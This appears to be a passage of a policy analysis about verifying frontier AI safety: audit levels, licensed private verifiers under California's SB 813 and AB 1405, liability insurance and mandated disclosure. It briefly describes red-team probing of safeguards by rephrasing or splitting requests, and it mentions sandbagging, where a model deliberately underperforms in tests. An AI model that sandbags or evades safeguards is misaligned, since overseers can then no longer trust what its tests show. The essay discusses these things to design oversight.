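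They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. The leading developers could easily afford these sums. Finding enough qualified auditors and persuading companies to give them access will probably be harder than paying for the audits.

A pilot in August 2026 made progress on confidentiality. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Miles Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment. Both sides approved the software before the encrypted model and questions went in. This kept Google's weights secret from AVERI and the questions secret from Google, so Google could not tune the model to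 the test. The pilot removes one excuse for refusing access. It still fell far short of an AAL-2 audit, because AVERI ran one set of safety questions on a single small model and did not examine the company behind it.

### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer's transparency report states that "safeguards block biological misuse". The developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a separate program, called a classifier, screens the model's inputs and outputs.

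At AAL-1, the auditor first switches the classifier off and puts its own private questions to the model to find out how much dangerous help the safeguards must block. It then switches the classifier on and tries to get the same help by rephrasing requests, splitting them into harmless-looking parts or using known tricks. It also reads an overview of the safeguards and asks key staff who is responsible for them.

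If none of 300 attempts succeeds, a standard statistical rule lets the auditor be 95 percent confident that attempts of this kind succeed less than about 1 percent of the time. But if the true rate were 0.5 percent, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have a 92 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92). Whether the safeguards "block" misuse therefore depends on how quickly the company notices and bans someone who keeps trying, and an AAL-1 auditor learns this mostly from the company. The auditor could conclude only that, in three weeks of testing, it found no reliable way past the safeguards on this version of the model.

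At AAL-2, the auditor would spend months on the same claim. It would repeat a sample of the developer's own biological tests to check whether the company reported its results fairly or picked the favourable ones. With some access to the model's internals, it could look for signs of *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately underperforms in a test. It would compare statistical signatures of the tested model and the one on sale to make sure customers get the version with the safeguards. It would also read release records and past incident reports, and ask staff in different departments what happened when someone got past the safeguards.

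The auditor could then say that the developer's results are reproducible, that the safeguards run in the product, and that managers followed the release procedure. It could still miss an unprotected copy of the model in a part of the company it did not sample. An AAL-1 audit of one model, for example, would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's undetected break-ins, and asking the company about past incidents would not have helped, because the company did not know about them. An AAL-2 auditor might have found them in the testing logs, but only if it sampled the right ones.

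### Licensed private verifiers

A developer has little reason to pay for a thorough audit that its competitors avoid, so most proposals give government some role. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to conduct the audits and public authorities to set minimum standards and punish negligence. They doubt that agencies can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they would rather not concentrate all power over AI oversight in one institution.

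The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed a more ambitious version called *regulatory markets*. The government decides which safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to pursue them (Weil, 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find the best methods. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, calls his version *private governance* and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation, in which the licensed bodies are called *independent verification organisations* (IVOs).

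An IVO would judge more than whether a company kept its promises. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom's team likens an IVO's work to an independent crash test of the product. This would close the gap in the Illinois audit that lets undemanding frameworks pass. It would also give the IVO much more power, because someone has to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. If the government sets only a vague outcome, the private verifier will in effect make that decision.

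The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Freedman and Hadfield say the IVOs would evaluate whether a company's framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The bill grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, that draft assigned licensing to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a budget of $100 million a year. On September 10, MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled.

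The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on October 4 he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The accord has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor could be embarrassed but would face no penalty under it.

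Connecticut has a law in place, but it creates only a multiyear pilot. According to Weil, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs under the pilot. A company with an IVO's certificate would have an advantage in court but would not be immune from liability.

### What California enacted

California's Senate approved the final version of SB 813 on August 30, 2026, by 37 votes to none, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9. Weil had written in July that the bill had failed. Before the Senate's final vote, the legislature removed the provision that Weil criticised. In an early version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private certifiers. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

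The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, is much milder. It uses Fathom's name for the verifiers but adopts only part of its model. It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for IVOs, designate those that qualify, and establish procedures for suspending or removing them. Designated IVOs must report each year on their methods and on funding changes that bear on their independence. The Act does not require any developer to hire one. It defines a "covered AI audit" as an examination of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A version from earlier in 2026 included a second kind of audit, against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

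The legal benefit of an audit is modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the exact meaning of this clause unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause could also hurt a developer because it applies whether or not the audit's result was good. An injured person might use the auditor's warnings to argue that the company knew about a danger and did nothing.

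AB 1405, signed on the same day, regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state. Auditors must avoid financial and business ties that would impair their objectivity, may not review their own earlier work, and must keep their reports for ten years. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way.

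On September 18 Newsom issued an executive order to speed up both laws. It moved the agency's deadline for publishing its IVO criteria under SB 813 from January 1, 2028 to May 1, 2027. It also moved the deadline for the auditors' register from January 1, 2029 to December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

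The order also asked officials and outside experts, including Hadfield, to consider much stronger measures. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists two that concern verification. One would place an IVO inside each frontier company for regular audits. The other would require outside verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already produce. The order gave the officials and experts until November 16 to submit recommendations, but any of these measures would need legislation to become law.

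### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Weil's main objection, which applies to nearly all these schemes, is that the developer typically chooses and pays its verifier. Issuers of securities chose and paid credit rating agencies in the same way before the 2008 financial crisis, and they could shop around for a favourable rating, which put pressure on the agencies to be lenient. Weil expects competition among IVOs to reward the most lenient verifier, although it is supposed to produce better methods.

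SB 813 allows an IVO to accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. Illinois has a similar rule. These rules stop a developer from paying a bonus for a good report, but it can still switch to another auditor the next year after an unfavorable one.

A verifier with few clients has a stronger financial incentive to hide a client's failings. Suppose a verifier has five clients, each worth $1 million a year, and expects to keep them for five years. Its future income is $25 million. If it reports a serious failing at one client and that client leaves, it keeps $20 million. If it stays quiet, it keeps the full $25 million unless the government finds out and withdraws its licence, in which case it loses everything. Staying quiet is therefore more profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above one in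 five. With fifty equal clients, that threshold falls to one in fifty. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so their verifiers will depend heavily on each one. Brundage and colleagues link the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals to auditors that relied on a few large clients.

They also find reason for optimism in Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation that companies pay to certify electrical goods because buyers avoid products without a trusted mark. Weil replies that this works because the people who buy a toaster are also the ones it might injure. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer, so customers have less reason to insist on a strict verifier. Weil is right about catastrophes, but customers of AI companies bear some of the harm from more ordinary failures, such as leaked data or faulty code, and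 may well prefer a demanding audit.

One way to remove the conflict is *assignment*, in which a public body chooses each developer's auditor from an approved list. In the example, the client could not dismiss the verifier, so the verifier would no longer lose $5 million by reporting a failing. But the public body could make a poor match, such as sending a biosecurity specialist to a company whose main problem is computer security. Changing auditors often would also waste the months it takes to learn how a company works.

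Under *pooled fees*, every developer pays into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and the fund pays the auditors. This works best when auditors are also assigned, since a developer that can choose its auditor can still reward a lenient one with more work. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and at AAL-3 they would require another source of payment. For the lower levels, they propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

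Their other main safeguard is an *auditor of auditors*, a nonprofit like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. In the example, it would help by raising the chance of getting caught.

Weil doubts that having a government body oversee private verifiers solves the problem. The overseer would need enough expertise to challenge the verifiers' technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies, and a government that could create such a body would have less need for private verifiers. Weil would make insurers the verifiers instead, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk.

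The objection is serious but overstated. Checking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than conducting all of them, and an overseer can spot a missing test or an undisclosed payment without repeating the whole evaluation. It would have more trouble spotting a subtle error of judgement, such as an auditor wrongly concluding that it had tried hard enough to get past a model's safeguards. Assigning auditors to developers and paying them from pooled fees would demand less technical skill from the government, because these measures weaken auditors' motive to be lenient rather than relying on the government to detect leniency. Neither California nor Illinois has adopted them.

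## The case for making insurers price the risk

Weil's plan would use insurers as verifiers. It can make frontier AI safer only if insurers can change how their clients behave and the law makes those clients pay for the harm they cause.

### How an insurer can regulate

An insurance policy has a *premium*, the price of the cover, and a *limit*, the most the insurer will pay out. It usually also has a *deductible*, the first part of any loss, which the client pays. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers use such contracts to set and enforce safety standards, sometimes better than the government does.

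Once a client has paid its premium, the insurer bears any covered loss, so it gains from every accident the client prevents. An insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium and win customers from competitors.

In their shorter version for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue give examples from several kinds of insurance. Car owners who install Lojack, a hidden transmitter for tracking stolen cars, often get a 20 percent discount. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill handles its waste, and product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warning labels. Car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags, and they also pay for an institute that crash-tests cars. No single driver would have paid for that research, but insurers that cover much of the market recover a good part of the benefit.

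A government agency usually has to decide whether everyone must take a precaution, but an insurer can offer a discount for it, and clients will take the precaution if it costs them less than the discount. An insurer might lower a frontier developer's premium if the developer screens requests about biology. It could also make access for its own engineers a condition of cover. A large deductible would leave the developer with some of the loss and therefore a reason to be careful.

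### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance gives a company less reason to prevent losses because the company no longer bears them, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concludes that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

Cristian Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance startup that could profit from the policies he recommends. He says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

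His framework starts from the care a company would take if it were well informed and bore the full cost of the harm it caused. Suppose a developer ought to spend $100 million a year on preventing a catastrophe, but competition leads it to spend only $60 million. Once insured, it becomes less careful and cuts its spending to $45 million. If the insurer's discounts and conditions add $30 million, the developer spends $75 million and the public is safer than before. If they add only $10 million, it spends $55 million and the public would have been better off without the insurance. If the developer had already been spending the full $100 million, the insurer could not have improved its level of care.

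Trout therefore asks why frontier developers take too little care. He finds that their precautions fall furthest short for rare, severe accidents that hurt people other than their customers, because customers reward a company for fixing everyday faults but rarely for preventing a disaster that has never happened.

Competition makes this worse, because a startup that loses money every month may fear falling behind more than a lawsuit over an unlikely catastrophe. Safety research is also expensive upfront, and rivals can copy the results. As evidence that developers neglect safety, Trout cites press reports that they rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is weaker evidence, because it measures what researchers want rather than how much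 developers ought to spend.

One developer's disaster could also turn the public against all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, yet each would rather let the others pay for precautions. Even if every developer means well, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous model by mistake grows with the number of developers, a problem philosophers call the *unilateralist's curse*. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a dangerous model as safe, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent (1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41).

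Trout adds that startup founders tend to be overconfident, and that the company willing to move fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Some developers may also count on a government rescue, though he is less sure of this because a disaster might just as well provoke a crackdown.

He gives less weight than he had expected to the *judgment-proof* problem, in which a company is too poor to pay for the harm it could cause. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that, though smaller startups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion in March 2025. A year later its valuation was $852 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). But a valuation is not cash, and investors might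 flee after a catastrophe, just when the company needed to raise money.

Trout's framework is useful for finding where insurance could help, but he does not try to measure the effects, so we cannot use it to judge whether the benefits would exceed the moral hazard. Most of the failings he identifies would also justify direct regulation or public research grants. He says he cannot compare insurance with licensing or direct supervision in any depth.

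### A narrow, deep mandate

Overconfident companies buy too little insurance, so Trout wants the government to make it compulsory. He warns that a badly designed requirement would achieve almost nothing. If every developer and every business using AI had to carry $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would spread their attention over thousands of small policies and learn about the risk by waiting for claims. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would insure themselves through *pure captives*, which are insurers owned by the firm they insure. A captive has little independence from its parent, so it can hardly correct the parent's overconfidence.

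He would instead apply the mandate only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks. Policies would need limits of about $2 billion or more and could not exclude harms such as biological weapons or critical infrastructure failure. The insurer would need a high financial strength rating, and pure captives would not qualify.

Insurers would probably not offer such cover unprompted. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects policies of up to a few hundred million dollars to cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit a year, and expects insurers to offer hardly any cover much above $500 million. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year.

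Trout prefers a *mutual*, a nonprofit insurer that belongs to its policyholders. The developers would elect its board, share the cost of safety research and get back any surplus. Each would have a financial reason to watch the others, because one member's disaster would cost them all money. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that many of the largest American law firms formed mutuals even though they compete fiercely and could have bought commercial insurance. If AI developers refused to cooperate, Trout would have the government threaten to set up a *joint underwriting association*, a pool through which insurers would have to offer the cover. He expects the pool to cost developers more than a mutual would and to produce somewhat less safety research.

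A mutual with so few members would be fragile. Five developers paying $200 million each would raise $1 billion a year, so a single $2 billion claim would use up two years of premiums. The mutual would need a lot of outside capital from the start. Trout relies on no single developer controlling the board, but the members might all prefer conditions that do not delay their releases. He also admits that insurers find it harder to prevent losses caused by criminals, and a terrorist using a model to build a weapon is one of the main dangers the state disclosure laws address.

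### A worked example

How much cover a developer carries determines whether the premium can change its behaviour. Suppose it faces a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. Safeguards costing $20 million a year would cut that chance to 0.1 percent. They reduce the expected loss from $50 million to $10 million a year, so society gains $40 million for $20 million. A *fair premium* equals the amount the insurer expects to pay out:

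| Cover | Fair premium without safeguards | Fair premium with safeguards | Annual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $1.5 million | $0.3 million | $1.2 million |
| $2 billion | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| $5 billion | $25 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million |

With $300 million of cover, the developer would spend $20 million on safeguards to save $1.2 million in premiums, so the saving gives it no reason to buy them. The saving would exceed the cost of the safeguards with $10 billion of cover and equal it with $5 billion, which is well above the $2 billion that Trout suggests as a minimum.

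Insurers add their expenses, the cost of holding capital and a margin for uncertainty to the fair premium. That is why the rates Trout heard are at least twelve times the 0.5 percent that would be fair here. If the insurer reduced the whole premium in proportion to the risk, even $2 billion of cover could make the safeguards worth buying. But much of the premium reflects the insurer's uncertainty, which a new safeguard may not reduce. The insurer could also refuse to cover a developer without the safeguards.

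The table leaves out losses the developer would have to pay itself. A rich developer with $300 million of cover could still lose $9.7 billion, so the safeguards would reduce its own expected losses by a further $38.8 million. The premium therefore matters most for a developer that could not pay those losses or does not take the danger seriously. Installing the safeguards could also delay a major release, and a month's delay could easily lose the developer more than $40 million in revenue.

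The example also assumes that the insurer knows both probabilities. Five developers that each had a 0.5 percent annual chance of disaster would together have one every forty years on average, so insurers could not learn these figures from past claims. They would have to work out how a disaster might happen and estimate how likely each step is. If the insurer could not tell whether a developer had the safeguards, it would charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured developer would save $20 million by leaving them out.

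Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that even crude prices can help. An insurer that knows only a developer's size and how widely customers use its models can charge more as these grow. Such a premium discourages reckless expansion, but it gives the developer no reason to choose a safer way to build a model.

### The insurer's own money

Weil argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that compulsory liability insurance would make insurers stake their own capital on their assessments of risk. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year and an insurer $10 million a year for $2 billion of cover. Either may lose the client by being strict. If both are lenient and a catastrophe follows, the auditor may lose its licence and reputation, but the insurer could have to pay out $2 billion, equal to 200 years of that client's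 premiums.

That advantage grows with the size of the policy. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. An insurer can also act on a suspicion by raising its price, whereas an auditor normally needs evidence before it can report a failing.

The incentive weakens when losses are rare. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.5 percent, the chance of ten years without one is 95 percent (0.995^10 ≈ 0.95). An insurer that asked few questions and charged too little could look shrewd for all ten years and would probably take business from more careful competitors. Trout reports a similar worry about illnesses such as asbestos poisoning, where claims arrive decades later and underwriters may leave the losses to their successors. Developers would also choose and pay their insurers, as they now do with auditors. And an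 insurer cannot lose more than it owns, so it can be judgment-proof too. Trout's rating requirement and his preference for a single specialised insurer would reduce these problems but would not give anyone quick feedback on whether the price was right.

Insurers would probably need hired verifiers, although Weil presents insurance as an alternative to them. Freedman and Hadfield write in Fortune that outsiders have no independent way to tell a frontier developer with excellent safety from a mediocre one. A new insurer would have the same problem and might hire an auditor to solve it. The auditor would then work for a client that loses money if the audit is too lenient, which would remove much of the conflict of interest that Weil criticises.

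### Why insurance needs liability

Liability insurance pays what the client legally owes to others. If a court would award the victims nothing, the insurer has no reason to charge for the danger or to prevent it. In the example, suppose courts would hold the developer liable in only half the cases where its model caused the $10 billion loss. The safeguards would then save the developer $20 million in premiums instead of $40 million, and it would have no financial reason to buy them.

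Under *negligence*, victims have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. According to an essay from LawAI, a legal research institute, courts will probably apply this rule narrowly. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the driver should have chosen a lighter car than an SUV. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer used established safety techniques, but not whether anyone should have built such a model at all, given how little people knew about controlling it. *Strict liability* would make the developer pay for the harm however careful it had been, so its insurer would also have to price the decision to build the model.

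*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic about negligence. American courts judge conduct by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common, so the paper argues that voluntary standards can already carry legal weight, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. This would help victims whose developer ignored a known precaution, but it would do little for victims of a harm that nobody yet knew how to prevent.

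A negligence standard could also undermine Trout's mutual. He says courts tend to compare a company with the best practice in its industry. A single insurer for all the frontier developers could therefore reduce its payouts by discouraging improvements that would raise the standard for everyone. Strict liability would remove that incentive. It would also leave less to dispute in court, so insurers would gain more by preventing accidents than by contesting blame. Trout's example is American workers' compensation, which made employers liable for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, and he credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with much of the improvement. Industrial technology also changed a great deal in those years, so it is hard to say how much the insurers contributed.

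Even strict liability has little effect on a company that cannot pay. Suppose the developer in the example has only $4 billion. A $10 billion loss would bankrupt it, but it would lose only the $4 billion. The safeguards are then worth only $16 million a year to it (0.4 percent of $4 billion), so it saves money by not buying them.

According to Trout, Weil considers this the main problem and would have the insurance pay only after the developer has used up its own assets. The safeguards would cut the premium on a policy for the remaining $6 billion by $24 million a year. Together with the $16 million, that gives the developer a $40 million incentive to buy them. If the insurer failed to notice the safeguards, the developer would still have the $16 million incentive, whereas it would have none under a policy covering the entire loss. Weil's arrangement therefore limits moral hazard better.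 Trout doubts that it would change much, because he thinks $20 billion of extra cover is small next to the wealth of most leading developers.

Other proposals deal with losses too large for any insurer to cover. Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay the government a compulsory fee based on the risk they create, and that they be held strictly and exclusively liable. The fee would work like a tax on risk, but officials would have to set the price, which Trout otherwise wants to leave to the market. An article in Lawfare proposes making frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could pay. Each company would then have a reason to monitor the others and perhaps to form a mutual insurer with them. Trout notes that American nuclear operators had a similar arrangement from 1975 and still did not regulate themselves effectively until after Three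 Mile Island. He thinks companies pay more attention to risk when they pay premiums in advance than when they face the prospect of a bill after a disaster.

Developers could also raise money from investors through catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money as collateral, and the developer would pay them regular interest. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money. The collateral would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, but the parties would have to agree beforehand on what counted as a catastrophe.

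### What disclosure would add

Insurers cannot reward safety they cannot observe. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls this the most fundamental failure in the market. Insurers do not know which models their clients run, how clients supervise them, or whether the controls clients describe exist. A developer's framework and transparency reports would at least give an underwriter a list of promised tests and safeguards that it could turn into questions and conditions.

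Public reports also let an insurer see how developers it doesn't insure test their models. If one company says it tests every model for sabotage and another never mentions sabotage, the insurer can ask the second one why. An insurer could require the same test from every applicant, and a mutual insurer that covered every frontier developer could set the common standard that the American disclosure laws lack.

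Insurance can also encourage developers to disclose their risks truthfully. Ben-Shahar and Logue explain that insurers often accept a client's answers at first and check them closely only after a claim. If they then find an important falsehood that affected the decision to insure or the price, they can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. This is much cheaper than investigating every applicant. The threat works less well for catastrophes, because a developer that expects to go bankrupt anyway may not care whether its insurer pays. To protect victims, a legislature that made insurance compulsory might have to make the insurer pay them first and recover the money from the developer afterwards.

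The state laws' ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could help, because it applies before any disaster. But in the example, a developer that falsely claimed to have the safeguards would save $40 million a year in premiums on $10 billion of cover, forty times California's maximum penalty for a violation. The public record may deter the developer more than the fine, because it must either repeat the lie in public or risk its insurer noticing that its public statements don't match what it told the insurer.

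Disclosure could also discourage insurers from protecting clients by hiding evidence. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written account might later help prove negligence. He says that laws requiring companies to report data breaches made this harder and shifted effort back to preventing harm, and he sees California's SB 53 as a step in the same direction. But incident reports under SB 53 go to the state in confidence, so insurers would still have to require clients to report incidents to them directly.

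## The case for direct government oversight

State officials already receive incident reports that an insurer would have to negotiate to get. Supporters of direct oversight want the government to do much more, including setting the safety standard, examining developers itself and, in some proposals, stopping a release. They doubt that publishing test results changes anyone's behavior, and they worry that requiring publication may discourage developers from testing at all.

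### Why disclosure laws multiply and rarely help

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) searched the statutes of California, Illinois and Michigan and found several hundred that require one party to give another a standard set of facts. They then reviewed research on whether such laws work, in fields from mortgages to surgery, and concluded that these laws generally fail.

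Disclosure laws multiply because they are politically easy to pass. After a scandal, a legislature can require disclosure without deciding how the business should behave. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) adds that disclosure appeals to every ideology and that companies would "rather disclose than be regulated", so the bills pass unopposed.

Frontier AI partly fits this account. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed the milder SB 53. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that in June 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to base a federal law on the three state laws and override the states. But OpenAI also proposed compulsory testing by a federal agency, which goes well beyond disclosure.

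Disclosure often fails because so many people have to do their part. Legislators must pick the right facts, companies must gather and present them, and recipients must read, understand and use them. Even a good form has to compete for the reader's attention. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a simpler mortgage disclosure that did well in its tests, but a borrower signing a mortgage receives at least fifty forms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that very simple disclosures, such as hygiene grades in restaurant windows, can work.

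A disclosure law that doesn't work can also do harm. It can give legislators an excuse to avoid a stricter rule, and it burdens small companies more because much of the cost is fixed. A company that has disclosed a harsh contract term in a form nobody reads can argue in court that it did not hide the term. After an accident, a frontier developer might similarly argue that it had disclosed the risk in its transparency report.

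### Whether expert readers change the picture

Most of this evidence comes from patients, borrowers and shoppers, whereas the AI laws depend on experts. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that consumer watchdogs might read disclosures and pass on what they learn, but they doubt that a legal duty helps much. Watchdogs can get the information anyway, often rely on their own product tests and customers' experience, and may give advice that is no easier to use than the disclosures. Ben-Shahar later wrote that reliable intermediaries largely substitute for compulsory disclosure and do not need it.

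Expert readers may also protect only themselves. The cable company Comcast sent its customers a contract that required them to settle disputes by arbitration unless they opted out within 30 days. The few who read that far could keep their right to go to court, while the rest lost it. Similarly, a bank that found something worrying in a system card could negotiate extra safeguards for its own account that would not protect the public.

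Experts still need some disclosure to assess frontier AI, even though an evaluator such as METR learns more from testing a model than from reading about it. A consumer magazine can buy a washing machine and take it apart, but an outsider cannot buy a model without its safeguards or test a system that the developer uses only internally.

Schwarcz, in *Ben-Shahar & Schneider Symposium Part IX*, calls the two critics "overly pessimistic". In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, the legal scholar Eric Orts gives the counterexamples of certified financial reports, which he thinks probably reduce fraud, and the information that the largest American financial institutions must give the Federal Reserve. The second example supports direct oversight at least as much as disclosure, because the recipient is a regulator with power over those institutions.

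Ben-Shahar and Schneider want legislators to find a remedy for each problem, which may sometimes mean outlawing a practice, but they do not recommend direct oversight. Another essay in The Regulatory Review goes further, calling disclosure a "fig leaf" and blaming society's failure to regulate markets effectively.

### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

A developer can publish only what it knows, so a law that requires it to publish unfavorable safety findings gives it a reason not to look for them.

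Suppose a test costs a developer 2 units. It has an 80 percent chance of a good result, which is worth 5 units because customers and officials will trust the model more. It has a 20 percent chance of a bad result, which costs the developer 30 units if the public learns of it.

- If the developer may withhold a bad result, the test is worth 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2, so the developer runs it.
- If the developer must publish either result, the test is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 − 2 = −4, so the developer does not run it.

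In this example the public learns less after the law than before, since even the good results disappear. But a developer may benefit from discovering a flaw, because it can fix the model before an expensive accident. If that knowledge is worth 25, it adds 0.2 × 25 = 5, and the test is worth +1 even when the developer has to publish. Testing is worthwhile only if the knowledge is worth more than 20. A developer will therefore keep looking for faults that would hurt its own business, and has the least reason to look for dangers that would mostly hurt other people.

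Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found a version of this effect in which a seller tests and discloses unless disclosure is mandatory. Their analysis treats testing as free. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers therefore assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding something, and the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described leads the seller to disclose the result. When the law forbids hiding results, buyers conclude from silence that the seller has not tested, so the seller can safely stay ignorant.

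*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines a more realistic case in which testing costs some firms more than others, and buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm has run a test. In the model, mandatory disclosure makes testing less valuable to a firm but never worthless, because a firm that knows its product's risk can choose a better price.

Suppose a firm would earn 25 if buyers knew its product was safe, 1 if they knew it was dangerous, and 9 if they knew only that the two were equally likely. A firm that must publish its results expects to earn (25 + 1) / 2 = 13 if it tests and 9 if it does not, so testing raises its expected earnings by 4. If the firm may stay silent, it earns the same amount, somewhere between 1 and 9, whether it skips the test or hides a bad result. Testing then gives it an even chance of earning 25 instead, which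 raises its expected earnings by between 8 and 12. A firm whose test costs 6 would therefore run it only if it could hide a bad result.

Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure reveals more of what firms know about product risks but gives them less reason to learn about those risks. The choice makes no difference under strict liability, because buyers who are sure of compensation no longer care about the risk. It is doubtful that this exception applies to frontier AI, since a catastrophe could cost more than the developer can pay.

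### What a duty to test would have to contain

Polinsky and Shavell say that if the government could control testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure. American product rules already require some testing. Bicycle makers must check that their brakes work for a 150-pound rider, and mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes. But nobody has to test the brakes with a heavier rider or measure how toxic the mattress smoke is. Regulators often know too little to require the right amount of testing.

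The American AI laws impose only an indirect duty to test. A large developer has to run the tests that its own framework promises, but it can avoid an awkward test by leaving it out of the framework. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act directly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and the Code of Practice adds detail. California would also require testing if its November 2026 recommendations became law.

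A duty to test also has to cover the quality of the test. In the first example, suppose the developer chooses a weak test that detects only one flaw in four. It gets a bad result 5 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, and the test is worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 30 − 2 = 1.25, compared with −4 for the thorough test. If readers cannot tell the two tests apart, the developer will run the weak one and publish the result. Someone other than the developer therefore has to decide how thorough the tests must be, or run them.

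### Reporting to the government in confidence

Confidential reporting could make developers less afraid of a bad result. If the developer lost 5 instead of 30 by reporting a bad result to officials, the thorough test would be worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 − 2 = 1, and the developer would run it. The real loss might be larger, since officials who learn of a danger may delay the release. Confidentiality also keeps details of a dangerous capability away from attackers.

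*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system of this kind. Developers would report evaluation results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, accidents and near misses to the government, other developers and independent experts. Only the government would see commercially sensitive details, such as the computing power and data behind a current training run. Developers would receive information only if they contributed some, which gives them a reason to take part. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which also employed two of the co-authors.

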